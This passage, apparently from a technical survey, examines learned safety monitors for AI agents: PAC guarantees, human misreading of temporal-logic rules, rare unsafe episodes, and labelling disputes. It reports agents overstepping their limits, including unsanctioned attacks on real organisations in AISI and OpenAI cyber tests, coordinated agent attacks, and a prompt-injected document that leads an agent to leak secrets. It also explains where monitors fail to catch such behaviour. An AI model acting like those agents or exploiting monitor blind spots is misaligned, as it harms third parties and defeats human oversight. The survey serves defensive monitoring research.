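| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13% | 66% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 6% | 82% |
| Warn the model | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | – | – |

The strictest setting cuts unsafe runs by 94%, but it also stops about 82% of the runs that would have gone well. If a monitor stopped runs at random, its two error rates would add up to 100%. Here they add up to between 79% and 89%, so the chain distinguishes safe from unsafe runs only slightly better than chance.

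Warning the model works considerably better than stopping it. Warnings cut unsafe runs by 65% and kept 80% of the completed tasks, even though θ was 0.9. A false alarm does much less harm when the model can read it and carry on. However, the model can also ignore a warning, and 14% of runs still became unsafe.

### What the guarantee covers

Wang and Wei also give a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee, a type of statement from learning theory about how far an estimate can be from the truth. Let p be the true probability that the agent stays safe and p̂ the probability computed from the learned chain. With enough recorded runs,

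Pr(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, there is at least a 95% chance that the collected runs give an estimate within 0.1 of the true probability. If p̂ is 0.75, the true probability could be 0.65. A monitor with θ = 0.7 would then not fire when it should, even though the estimate is within the guaranteed error of 0.1.

The proof assumes that the agent's behaviour is a Markov chain over the chosen states. Wang and Wei state that the guarantee does not cover errors from a poor choice of states. Such errors can make a monitor useless. In another version of the office agent example, suppose that in half the runs that reach P, the agent has read a malicious document containing an instruction to send the secret, and no predicate records this. Each step in these runs leads to a leak with probability 0.2, to a safe ending with probability 0.2, and back to P otherwise, so half of them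 leak. In the other runs, the agent never leaks, and each step leads to a safe ending with probability 0.4 and back to P otherwise.

Averaged over both kinds of run, the transition probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, as in the original chain. The learned risk is 25% for every run, and this average is accurate with unlimited data. A monitor with θ = 0.7 would never fire, so it would miss every leak.

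The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the experts' definition of "unsafe" is right, how many false alarms the threshold will cause, or whether the agent will behave in deployment as it did in the recorded runs. It doesn't cover the effect of an intervention either, because the agent may no longer follow the chain after reading a warning.

The experiments did not meet the guarantee's conditions. Wang and Wei calculate that the household chains would need between 530 and about 100,000 runs for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, but they used 30. The count adjustment makes the full guarantee impractical for driving because the car stays in the same state more than 99.9% of the time, so small errors in rare transitions greatly change the final probability. Wang and Wei therefore use the raw counts for driving and accept a weaker guarantee, which covers only the monitored property and needs 185 to 1,016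 runs.

The lower figure, 185, is the standard number of independent runs for estimating a single proportion, ln(2/δ)/(2ε²) = 184.4, rounded up. With 30 runs, the same formula gives ε = 0.25. If the estimate is 0.5, the true value could then be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, a range that contains all three thresholds in the driving test. Wang and Wei acknowledge this gap and say they wanted to find out whether the monitor helps with realistic amounts of data. The household results suggest that it helps somewhat, but they are ordinary test measurements, and the PAC theorem does not strengthen them.

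### How much depends on the predicates

Cho and colleagues compared their features with their own implementation of ProbGuard on five datasets that had no written safety predicates. They used each activity as a state and treated the activities most associated with failure as unsafe. They tried 20 settings and reported the best result for each dataset. ProbGuard's AUROC averaged 0.641, compared with 0.817 for their features.

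The comparison puts ProbGuard at a disadvantage because it removes the expert predicates the method depends on and replaces safety with task failure. Cho and colleagues' own method also had access to message lengths and error rates, which this version of ProbGuard lacked. The comparison does show that with no predicates supplied and only activity names as states, the same probability calculation that warned of some traffic violations many seconds ahead was only moderately better than chance.

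## Whether people can read a learned monitor

Papers on learning temporal formulas, decision trees or rule sets usually call the results readable because they are short and every part has a defined meaning. Whether a person can do anything useful with them depends on the task. The table lists four tasks, using as its example the office agent's rule F(r ∧ (¬a U s)), which blocks a send after an unapproved read.

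| Task | Example | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the verdict | Will the monitor fire on "a r s"? | Share of episodes on which a person's prediction matches the monitor's verdict |
| Explain an alarm | Which events made it fire on "r z s"? | Share of alarms for which a person names the deciding events |
| Find a fault | Does the rule let any leak through? | Share of faulty rules that a person rejects, share of sound rules rejected by mistake, and time to find a fault |
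| Repair the rule | How should it change if approval in advance counts? | Error rates of the repaired rule on new episodes |

A program can compute formula size and tree depth without human participants. Depth is a suitable measure when someone needs to understand a single alarm. Total size is more suitable when a reviewer is looking for faults, because the reviewer has to consider every branch of the tree. Both measures are proxies for human performance, and experiments have to establish how well they predict it.

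Papers often address only one of these tasks. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls a monitor interpretable if it traces a predicted violation back to the individual predicates that cause it. That helps explain an alarm, but it doesn't help a reviewer decide whether the formula was the right one.

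### Misreading short formulas

Greenman and Saarinen (2022) ran the first study of how people misunderstand linear temporal logic. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later paper by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, extended this work to LTLf with five surveys. The surveys used short formulas about devices with three on/off features, such as a panel of coloured lights. The participants were 40 students from two LTLf courses, 24 researchers from a symposium on the logic and their colleagues, and a class of beginners who answered two surveys on ordinary LTL. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

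| Task | LTLf students, 2023 and 2024 | Researchers | Beginners, first and second survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a trace satisfies a formula | 2%, 3% | 8% | 27%, 20% |
| Explain why a trace fails | 20%, 4% | 22% | – |
| Describe a formula in English | 16%, 16% | 20% | 48%, 39% |
| Write a formula from English | 21%, 25% | 34% | 66%, 63% |

People who knew the logic found it easy to decide whether a trace satisfies a formula, which is what they would need to do to predict a verdict. Writing a formula, which a repair may require, was the hardest task for every group. The researchers' results probably understate what experts can do with more time, because the researchers had 15 minutes during a conference and only 11 of them claimed to know LTLf specifically. The 2023 students and the researchers had high error rates on explanations, mostly because of multiple-choice questions to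 which two answers could apply. The 2024 students answered in their own words and had an error rate of 4%.

Some of the mistakes would matter for the office agent. When asked to write "red is on exactly once", people often gave F(red ∧ X G ¬red), which says that red is on at some point and stays off afterwards, but allows red to be on earlier too. Greenman and colleagues counted 24 such answers. A person who made the same mistake when reading F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) would think that it covers the whole episode. They would expect the monitor not to fire on the disputed episode "a r s", because the agent did get approval, but it does fire. They would have confused the rule with its rival ¬a U (r ∧ (¬a U s)), which does not fire there.

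Another common mistake is to forget that "until" requires its second part to happen. A reader who forgets this would expect the monitor to fire on "r", where nothing ever leaves the system. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026), in *Eventually, Understanding*, illustrate that "x until y" is also ambiguous about whether x has to stop being true when y becomes true. LTL doesn't require this.

A good interface can help people with no training in logic. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), such people used a tool called ASQ-IT to write LTLf queries about an agent's behaviour, and most understood the output. Some had trouble with constraints and with the syntax for relations between agents. However, these users started with their own questions, whereas someone reviewing a learned monitor has to read a formula they didn't write and work out what it permits.

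### Finding a fault in a specification

*STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested 62 adults on that harder task, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems). Each participant saw 30 starting positions in a game of capture the flag, each with an STL specification that constrained the blue team's movements. For each position, they chose one of three answers: every plan that meets the specification wins the game, some plan that meets it loses, or no plan can meet it. They could earn money for correct answers.

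The specifications appeared as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The trees imitated the output of STL learners, including an earlier method from Bombara and Belta's group.

The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This is above the 33% expected from guessing among three answers, but below the score of about 50% that a participant would have got by answering "valid" every time, since half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

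Participants also tended to make the more dangerous kind of error. They usually judged valid specifications correctly, but were wrong more often than right about those that allowed blue to lose. The equivalent fault in a monitor is a miss, where it fails to flag a bad episode. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people looked for one winning plan and stopped once they found it. They also reanalysed Greenman and Saarinen's data and found a similar tendency among people who already knew LTL.

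Accuracy did not differ significantly between formulas, text and trees, although participants tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't be the whole problem. Participants familiar with formal methods scored slightly better, but they were very confident in their answers, and just as confident when they were wrong. An organisation would therefore learn little about whether a rule is safe from how confident an expert is.

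*STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) tested whether making people work through examples would improve these results. The 55 participants each judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid for a simpler game, in which an agent had 30 steps to reach a target without coming too close to an opponent. A control group only gave answers. The other groups first had to draw runs that met the specification, either three winning runs before answering "valid" or one losing run before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, a runtime monitor checked each run and rejected any that broke the specification.

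| Group | Accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them were not significant. Each group had 13 to 15 people after exclusions, so the experiment could not have ruled out a modest benefit. Hurley and colleagues consider accuracy of 60% to 70% unacceptable for most practical uses.

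Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the specification they were supposed to meet, although some participants had submitted runs carelessly. With feedback, the monitor rejected 108 of 506 runs (21%). This is a far higher error rate than the LTLf students had when matching traces to short formulas. Specification length is a plausible reason, since these specifications had 43 to 97 symbols, but the tasks and participants also differed.

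Participants who could draw a correct run still sometimes made the more serious mistake. When a specification was faulty, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that met it. Participants could find several good runs and wrongly conclude that there were no bad ones.

Learned monitors differ from the formulas in these studies in ways that could make them easier or harder to read. The office agent's formula has seven symbols, while those of Siu and colleagues had 17 to 49. Neither study found a significant effect of complexity within the range it tested, but neither tested a formula as short as the office agent's. Most participants were also new to the logic and the game, whereas a reviewer would normally know the agent and its tools. But the game had a clear definition of winning, and a reviewer has no such definition of a leak to use when judging "a r s".

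Both teams propose better ways to present a rule. Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs next to it, or asking people to choose between several rules, because people shown only one are inclined to approve it. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically generating edge cases, such as runs that satisfy an STL formula by a very small margin.

The distinguishing traces of Roy and Huang could provide edge cases for LTLf. A reviewer who sees that F(r ∧ X s) does not flag the trace "r z s" has found the fault without searching all possible episodes. This looks like the most promising remedy, but Roy and Huang used a simulated teacher, so it still needs to be tested with people.

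*Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a similar tool for repairing formulas, called STL Debugger. The user writes a formula, inspects example signals to see where its meaning differs from what they intended, and revises it. The paper reports that this helped even people with a background in logic, but the evidence is its writers' own experience with the tool.

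### What AutoSpec's practitioners rated

AutoSpec, which revises an expert's rules to fit labelled traces, is one of the few methods for learning agent monitors whose developers asked other people to judge the output. Ma and colleagues recruited ten practitioners with more than a year's experience building or deploying machine-learning systems. For each of four scenarios, two with code and two with a household robot, they saw a trace, its correct label, and the explanations from AutoSpec's rules and from a language-model classifier. The participants rated both methods from 1 to 5.

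| Rating | AutoSpec's rules | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of understanding the decision | 4.97 | 3.45 |
| Ease of modifying the method | 4.83 | 2.73 |
| Trust for use in production | 4.80 | 2.77 |

AutoSpec won 101 of 120 comparisons, and the other 19 were ties. The participants had sensible reasons for preferring rules. With a rule, they could see which predicate had fired and propose a specific change, whereas they feared that a small change to the classifier's prompt might unblock other dangerous calls.

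But these ratings are opinions about understanding. Participants did not have to predict a verdict on a new trace or notice a fault, because the correct label was already on the screen. They did suggest edits, but Ma and colleagues do not report whether the edits reduced errors. With an average of 4.97, nearly every rating was the maximum, so the scale could not have distinguished a good rule from a slightly better one.

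The trust rating is the least informative of the three. It came from four scenarios, while the household rules raised false alarms on about a third of the safe traces in the held-out test. Participants who liked the form of the rules could not have learned this from the explanations. Siu and colleagues did measure both confidence and accuracy, and found the same gap between them.

Ma and colleagues could improve the study with only small changes. They could hide the labels, include rules with known faults, and count how many of those faults the participants find. They could then run each suggested repair on new traces.

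### Short rules with opaque predicates

Suppose the office agent's monitor uses this rule:

s ∧ the message contains confidential information

The rule has one operator and two predicates, and anyone can read it. But if a language model evaluates the second predicate, a reader can't predict the verdict on a message that summarises a secret without quoting it. When the alarm fires, the log records only that the model classified the message as confidential. A reviewer will probably find no fault in the rule, because the faults are in the model's classifications. Fixing one means rewording a prompt, which may change other verdicts. Switching to a new model can also change verdicts, even though the text of the rule stays the same.

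The rule also can't be more sensitive than its predicate. If the model misses 20% of the confidential messages in unsafe sends, the monitor misses those sends too. In the extreme case, the whole monitor could be "eventually, the model classifies the run as unsafe", a formula of size two that is as opaque as the model.

Predicates written as ordinary code can also mislead, though less seriously. In an example from Ma and colleagues, a rule blocks any "destructive operation" that does not target a temporary file. A reader would expect this to cover `shutil.rmtree`, a Python function that deletes an entire folder, but the rule misses it, and AutoSpec has to add a separate branch for it. But here a suspicious reader can open the predicate's code and see which operations it recognises. Ma and colleagues also allow predicates to depend on an agent's history or state, so a rule about one event may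 contain a lot of hidden logic.

An explicit rule still has some value when one of its predicates is opaque. In the example, a reader can be certain that the monitor fires only if the agent proposes to send something. An evaluator can also test the opaque predicate on its own, by giving people a set of messages and comparing their judgements with the model's. Evaluators should therefore report formula size together with the size of the code behind each predicate and, for predicates that a model evaluates, how often people correctly predict the result.

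### Audit and false assurance

The strongest reason to make a monitor readable is that labelled episodes can't reveal every fault. Someone reading AutoSpec's exception for package managers can ask about malicious packages, and someone reading the driving formula that counts black pixels can ask about dark objects other than the lead car. Readable rules also make local corrections possible, and an operator can approve them, record them and defend them after an accident.

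The reply is that a readable but inaccurate monitor can be worse than one that nobody claims to understand, because people stop looking for its faults. The experiments give some support to this. Suppose 20 of 100 learned rules are faulty, and reviewers approve 12 of those 20 along with 60 of the 80 sound ones. The review lowers the share of faulty rules only from 20% to 17%, but people may stop looking for faults in the 72 rules that passed.

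These results undermine the assumption that a person who has read a rule has checked it. They do not show that an opaque monitor is preferable. None of the experiments with right and wrong answers gave a comparison group an opaque monitor to check, and it is hard to see how such a group could find a fault except by testing. An organisation that relies on human review could measure how well that review works by planting known faults in some rules and counting how many its reviewers catch.

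## The shortage of unsafe episodes

Testing a monitor on new episodes can reveal faults that its readers overlook. But measuring its miss rate requires unsafe episodes, and the logs of working agents contain very few. Tests that provoke unsafe behaviour produce many more, but under conditions that differ from ordinary use.

### Rates in ordinary use and in tests

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, many of them during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour). That is at most about one moderate alert per 10,000 runs. The true number of unsafe runs could be higher, because the monitor may miss some.

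How rare unsafe episodes are also depends on what counts as unsafe. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 breakdowns that developers had objected to. In 38% of them, the agent broke an explicit constraint, so a team that calls every such violation unsafe would have thousands of examples. But 90.5% of the breakdowns led to extra work and lost trust rather than irreversible damage. These figures leave out any harm that developers didn't notice or mention, and the model's severity ratings matched experts' ratings in only 64% of a sample.

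The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, recorded much more serious behaviour in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber-security test (8.2%). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%), and other models took none in 44 runs. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of models tested.

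These percentages come from tests and are not deployment rates. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it had to go beyond the task's scope to succeed. AISI warns that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is outside testing.

### What a test without misses can show

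Suppose a monitor catches all of n unsafe episodes that played no part in its training. If its true miss rate is m and the episodes are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for m gives a 95% upper bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The last column of the table shows how many ordinary episodes it would take, on average, to find n unsafe ones if one in 10,000 is unsafe.

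| Unsafe episodes, none missed | Upper bound on miss rate | Ordinary episodes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 20,000 |
| 10 | 26% | 100,000 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 500,000 |
| 299 | 1.0% | about 3 million |

A monitor with a miss rate above 5.8% would catch all of 50 unsafe episodes less than 5% of the time. The office agent has only two labelled unsafe episodes, so even a monitor that caught both in a fair test could still miss three quarters of future leaks. When a monitor catches all n unsafe episodes and n is large, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is roughly 3/n, so halving the bound takes twice as many unsafe episodes.

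### Precision when unsafe episodes are rare

Rarity also lowers precision. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, and a monitor has a recall of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. A million episodes would give these results:

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 9,999 |
| Silence | 5 | 989,901 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, a precision of 0.94%. The false alarm rate would have to fall below 0.01% for half the alarms to be correct. Operators can at least check this rate, because safe episodes are plentiful. If a monitor raised no false alarms on about 31,500 safe episodes, the 95% upper confidence bound on its false alarm rate would be at the required level.

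Misses are much harder to find. The 989,906 silent episodes contain only five unsafe ones, so a reviewer who read 10,000 of them at random would have about a 5% chance of finding any. Operators learn of most misses only if someone reports them. OpenAI says its monitor flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. That is good evidence about misbehaviour that people notice, but not about misbehaviour that goes unnoticed.

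Benchmark proportions hide this problem. For example, *TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) used 1,300 benign and 300 abnormal behaviours in each scenario. With that mix, the monitor in the table would have a precision of 96%.

An error rate also depends on whether it is measured per action or per episode. Anthropic's coding agent has an "auto mode", in which a classifier decides which actions can run without the user's approval. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls, according to gu-log (2026). If errors were independent, an episode of 100 calls would have a 33% chance of at least one false alarm. Errors probably cluster in certain episodes, which would make the real figure lower.

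Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes one customer's team, which found a blocked action in roughly 10% of its sessions. This figure combines correct and false alarms, but it still sets an upper limit on precision. If only one session in 10,000 were unsafe, at most one in 1,000 of the sessions with a blocked action could be unsafe. Auto mode also blocks less serious behaviour, so its actual precision is probably higher. Frequent interruptions also cause what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention to them.

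### Many episodes from one incident

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents communicated on a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack. These runs could seem to solve the shortage, because if a monitor caught all 700, the formula above would give an upper bound of 0.43% on its miss rate.

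That bound would be far too optimistic because the runs were not independent. The agents exchanged information and worked on joint projects, and nine of 30 runs that METR sampled included assignments that originated with a single coordinating agent. A rule that recognises or misses the common plan in one run will probably do the same in many others. In the extreme case, the monitor catches either all 700 runs or none, so the test contains only one independent case and the upper bound is 95%.

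Survey statisticians often approximate the effective number of independent cases in a group of N as

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two members of the group. Here, it measures how strongly the monitor's success on one run goes with its success on another. With N = 700 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number is about ten, which raises the upper bound to roughly 26%. The value of 0.1 is only an illustration, but it shows that even a weak correlation removes most of the apparent evidence.

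AISI's ten runs have the same problem. AISI writes that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity. One agent also left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Developers should account for dependence between episodes when they divide their data. If they split the 700 runs at random, the monitor will train on some participants in the attack and be tested on their collaborators. A fairer split keeps all the episodes from an incident in the same set, either training or test. Developers should also report the number of incidents along with the number of episodes, because 20 unrelated leaks could give a better estimate of the miss rate on future incidents than 700 runs from one attack.

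### Simulated, elicited and synthetic episodes

A simulator can produce thousands of crashes without hurting anyone, but the scenarios may vary little, as in the driving studies by Nesterini and colleagues. Simulating an office is harder, because the agent needs convincing documents, colleagues and mailboxes. The agent may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation. AISI's agents had access to the real internet, but AISI still cannot tell how far the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

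Red-teaming can fill specific gaps in the training data. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) train a language model to judge each proposed action before it runs. Other language models extend the training data by writing tasks for violations that have few examples or that the current monitor gets wrong. Each unsafe run has a benign counterpart with the same goal and opening but one different detail, such as a permission or a recipient. Another model checks the workflow and the labels.

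The office agent's "r s" and "r a s" would make a good pair of this kind. Such pairs also help with learning readable rules, because they make it harder for a learner to rely on irrelevant differences, such as the coding style that may have set AutoSpec's safe traces apart.

A miss rate measured on red-team episodes is not an estimate of the miss rate in deployment. Gu and colleagues choose rare categories and difficult cases, so a monitor could have a higher miss rate on their data than in ordinary use. The rate could also be lower if real failures take forms that the red team didn't think of.

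Eliciting unsafe behaviour can itself be dangerous. In AISI's test, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected the code. AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, but AISI admits that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases. It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. These controls make elicited data harder to collect and may make the test conditions less realistic.

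Developers can also write or generate unsafe traces without running an agent in a real environment. Gu-log, for example, reports miss rates for Anthropic's auto mode of 17% on 52 real "overeager" actions and 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out. Standard 95% intervals are about 9% to 30% for the real actions and 4% to 7% for the synthetic attempts. The synthetic estimate is much more precise, but it concerns a different kind of behaviour, so the gap doesn't show whether synthetic examples are easier to catch. Testing that would require real and synthetic examples of the same hazard.

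One reasonable response is to combine several kinds of evidence. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* combines red-teaming, a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, and real production sessions. It reports that auto mode matched or outperformed manual review on every measure. That comparison can help decide whether to replace manual approval, but it does not give the absolute miss rate.

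### Giving unsafe episodes more weight

A learner can also count each unsafe episode more heavily, as Nesterini and colleagues do. Gu and colleagues likewise give the same total weight to steps where the monitor should intervene and steps where it should let the agent continue. If 100 of a million episodes are unsafe, giving safe and unsafe episodes equal total weight makes each unsafe episode count as much as 9,999 safe ones.

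Such weighting adds no information. A learner that counts "r s" a thousand times still learns nothing about "r z s". The weighting also magnifies labelling errors, since one episode wrongly marked unsafe has as much influence as 9,999 safe ones.

Equal weights can also favour a monitor that is unsuitable for deployment. Suppose monitor A has a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 1%, while monitor B has a miss rate of 20% and a false alarm rate of 0.01%. The average of the two error rates is 3% for A and about 10% for B, so a learner with equal weights selects A. But if one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, fewer than 1% of A's alarms are correct, compared with 44% of B's. A is still the better choice if a miss would be disastrous and an alarm only leads to a question for the user. If every alarm stops the agent, people may keep only B switched on.

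The same caution applies to Youden's J, which Gu and colleagues use to summarise their results. Youden's J is recall minus the false alarm rate. Their monitor scores 53.0 points, and the model they compare it with scores 46.2. A monitor that scores 53.0 could have a recall of 53% and no false alarms, or a recall of 100% and false alarms on 47% of safe cases.

### Learning from safe episodes only

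The last remedy is to learn from safe episodes alone. The learner looks for a formula that describes them, and the monitor fires once a run can no longer satisfy that formula. Neider and Roy (2025) point out in *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* that collecting examples of undesired behaviour can be infeasible or dangerous in areas such as autonomous driving and medical devices.

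But if the only requirement is to fit the safe traces, the smallest solution is the formula "true". Every trace satisfies it, so the monitor never fires. At the other extreme, a formula that lists the recorded traces fits them equally well and forbids everything else. Neider and Roy describe three conditions that together exclude both extremes:

1. The formula is true of every safe trace.
2. Its size is at most n.
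3. No other formula that meets the first two conditions is strictly stricter, meaning that it permits only some of the traces that this formula permits and no others.

The third condition is called *language minimality* because a formula's language is the set of traces it permits. It excludes the formula "true" whenever a stricter formula of size n or less fits the data. The size limit prevents the learner from simply listing the traces.

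*Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* gives an algorithm that starts with the formula "true" and repeatedly uses a solver to find another formula that fits. If the new formula is stricter, it replaces the current one. The algorithm then adds an artificial unsafe example, a trace that only the old formula permits, so that the solver cannot return to the old formula. If the new formula permits a trace that the current one forbids, the algorithm adds that trace instead, which rules out the new formula. It discards equivalent formulas and stops when the solver finds nothing new.

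These artificial examples only guide the search, and nobody has judged them harmful. This matters for the office agent, whose three safe episodes are "r a s", "s r" and "r". The table shows how monitors based on four formulas would respond to other episodes.

| Formula for safe runs | Size | r s | r r s | r z s | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | 1 | silent | silent | silent | silent |
| G ¬z | 3 | silent | silent | alarm | alarm |
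| ¬F(z ∨ (r ∧ X s)) | 8 | alarm | alarm | alarm | alarm |
| ¬F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) | 8 | silent until s, then alarm | silent until s, then alarm | silent until s, then alarm | silent |

With n = 3, "the agent never does anything unrelated" (G ¬z) meets all three conditions, because z happens to be missing from the safe episodes. The resulting monitor allows both known leaks and stops harmless work. Raising n to 8 admits the intended rule, in the last row, but the learner still can't return it because the formula in the third row has the same size, fits the same three episodes and is stricter. That formula catches the leaks but also fires at every unrelated event.

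More varied safe episodes would help. If the log included unrelated events in many positions, neither formula that bans z would fit. If it contained every sequence that the intended rule permits, that rule would be the only solution with n = 8, apart from equivalent formulas. A real log contains only some of the permitted sequences, so language minimality tends to select formulas that also ban permitted behaviour the agent doesn't usually show.

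The learner can also be too permissive. The experiments used 12 common formula patterns, with 10,000 generated traces of ten events for each. The faster of the two algorithms returned a formula at least as strict as the original for five patterns, and the slower one did so for three. A monitor based on such a formula catches every violation of the original rule, possibly with extra false alarms. For the other patterns, the learned formula permits at least one trace that the original forbids. The faster algorithm also limits the length of the traces it uses to compare formulas, so it does not guarantee language minimality.

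*Learning Temporal Logic Properties* (Gaglione, Roy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test with a simulated drone in which the learner found that "a change in yaw angle is always accompanied by a change in roll angle". A monitor using this formula would fire the first time the drone turned without rolling, whether or not that was dangerous. The paper adds that the drone's traces came from three groups meant to represent different strategies, but the formulas described the whole data set.

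The equivalent for numerical signals is to choose the tightest threshold that fits the data. *LOGSAFE* (2024) defines this task for STL formulas with an open parameter. In the six short drives used earlier to grow a decision tree, the smallest gap in any safe drive was 4 metres, reached by a slow car, so the tightest rule of the form "the gap is always at least α" has α = 4. This rule fires on the unsafe drive that came within 3 metres. It misses the other unsafe drive, in which a fast car's smallest gap was also 4 metres, because the threshold is the same for fast and slow cars.

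Learning from safe episodes also requires someone to confirm that they are safe. If one episode in 10,000 is unsafe, an unreviewed log of a million contains about 100 unsafe ones. The formula has to be true of every trace in the log, so it permits the behaviour in any unsafe episode that goes undetected.

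## Disagreement over which episodes are unsafe

Reviewers need some idea of what "unsafe" means to confirm that an episode is safe, but the definition varies across agent-safety datasets.

### What a label can record

An "unsafe" label can mean at least five different things. For each meaning, the table gives a case where none of the other four clearly applies.

| What the label records | Case |
|---|---|
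| Harm occurred | The agent sends a contract to a client with approval, and a thief later steals it from the client's mailbox. |
| A broken rule | The agent cancels the right flights, but writes to the customer and calls a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbid. |
| An unacceptable risk | With permission, the agent deletes the only copy of a folder, and nobody turns out to need it. |
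| Lack of authorisation | The agent looks at a colleague's calendar without asking, to find a time for a meeting. |
| Task failure | The agent books a room that is too small. |

The choice of labels affects what a monitor can learn. Nothing in the agent's log distinguishes the stolen contract from thousands that arrived safely, so a learner given harm labels could fit that episode only by accident.

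The flight case is a test run from *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026). A customer with seven reservations asked an agent to cancel the duplicates. The agent cancelled the right two, and the benchmark gave it full marks. The paper's tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract rules from the agent's instructions and check the log against them. It scored the run 85 out of 100, flagging four messages that combined text with a tool call, four overly subjective or polite remarks, and a missing check that the cancellations had gone through. The missing check was a step in a plan that AgentPex itself had predicted, so the operator may never have required it. If every broken rule counted as unsafe, a monitor could learn to stop an agent for commenting on an itinerary.

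Datasets also differ in how they treat task failure. *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of 569 short agent records, leaves out episodes in which the agent fails at its task without causing a safety problem. *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) includes "functional and opportunity harm", which covers incorrect analysis and wasted resources. The room that is too small could therefore be unsafe in *ATBench* and out of scope in *R-Judge*. A developer who pooled the two datasets would be training on two definitions of "unsafe".

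### Does earlier approval cover a later read?

The disagreement over the office agent's episode "a r s" is about authorisation. Two formulas fit the other data equally well, but F(r ∧ (¬a U s)) fires on this episode and ¬a U (r ∧ (¬a U s)) does not.

Under the second formula, if an approval comes before any leak, the monitor raises no alarm for the rest of the episode, however many secrets the agent reads and sends. A reviewer who accepts "a r s" might reject that and prefer a third policy, under which each approval covers one send. All three policies classify the five labelled episodes the same way.

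| Episode | Approval must follow the latest read | One approval covers the rest of the episode | Each approval covers one send |
|---|---|---|---|
| a r s | unsafe | safe | safe |
| a r s r s | unsafe | safe | unsafe |
| r a s s | safe | safe | unsafe |

A label for "a r s" therefore settles only part of the dispute. Existing datasets don't settle the dispute either, because their conventions conflict. Yuan and colleagues label a risky action unsafe even if the user requested it, unless the agent asks for confirmation. An approval given before the agent reads the secret looks more like a request than a confirmation, so their convention favours "unsafe".

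Gu and colleagues, who built the step-by-step monitor StepSafe, tell the model that checks their labels to watch for consent requirements that the policy does not state. If the office's policy requires approval but doesn't specify when it must be given, this convention favours labelling the episode "safe".

### Who labels, and how often they agree

Developers often choose an episode's label before generating it. In *AgentDoG* (2026), which trains a model to judge agent runs, a planning program first chooses a risk and whether the agent will handle it safely. Other programs then write an episode to match. Rules and a language-model judge filter out faulty episodes, including those that don't match their labels, and keep about 52%. This produces consistent labels cheaply, but it probably also removes many of the borderline cases that reviewers would disagree about.

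Users also label episodes when they approve or reject tool calls. These labels come from real work and are good evidence of what the user authorised, but they are weaker evidence of safety. A user may reject a harmless call because it isn't useful, or approve a dangerous one because of the approval fatigue that Anthropic describes.

Expert annotators have more time and written guidelines. Six of R-Judge's authors labelled its records by consensus. Yuan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.91 between people's and GPT-4's scores for explanations of a risk, but this does not measure agreement on the labels. In their tests, GPT-4o caught 85% of the unsafe records and wrongly flagged 48% of the safe ones. Newer models match R-Judge's labels much better. Gu and colleagues report a macro F1 score (the average of the two classes' F1 scores) of 94.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 on R-Judge, but only 77.2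 on ATBench.

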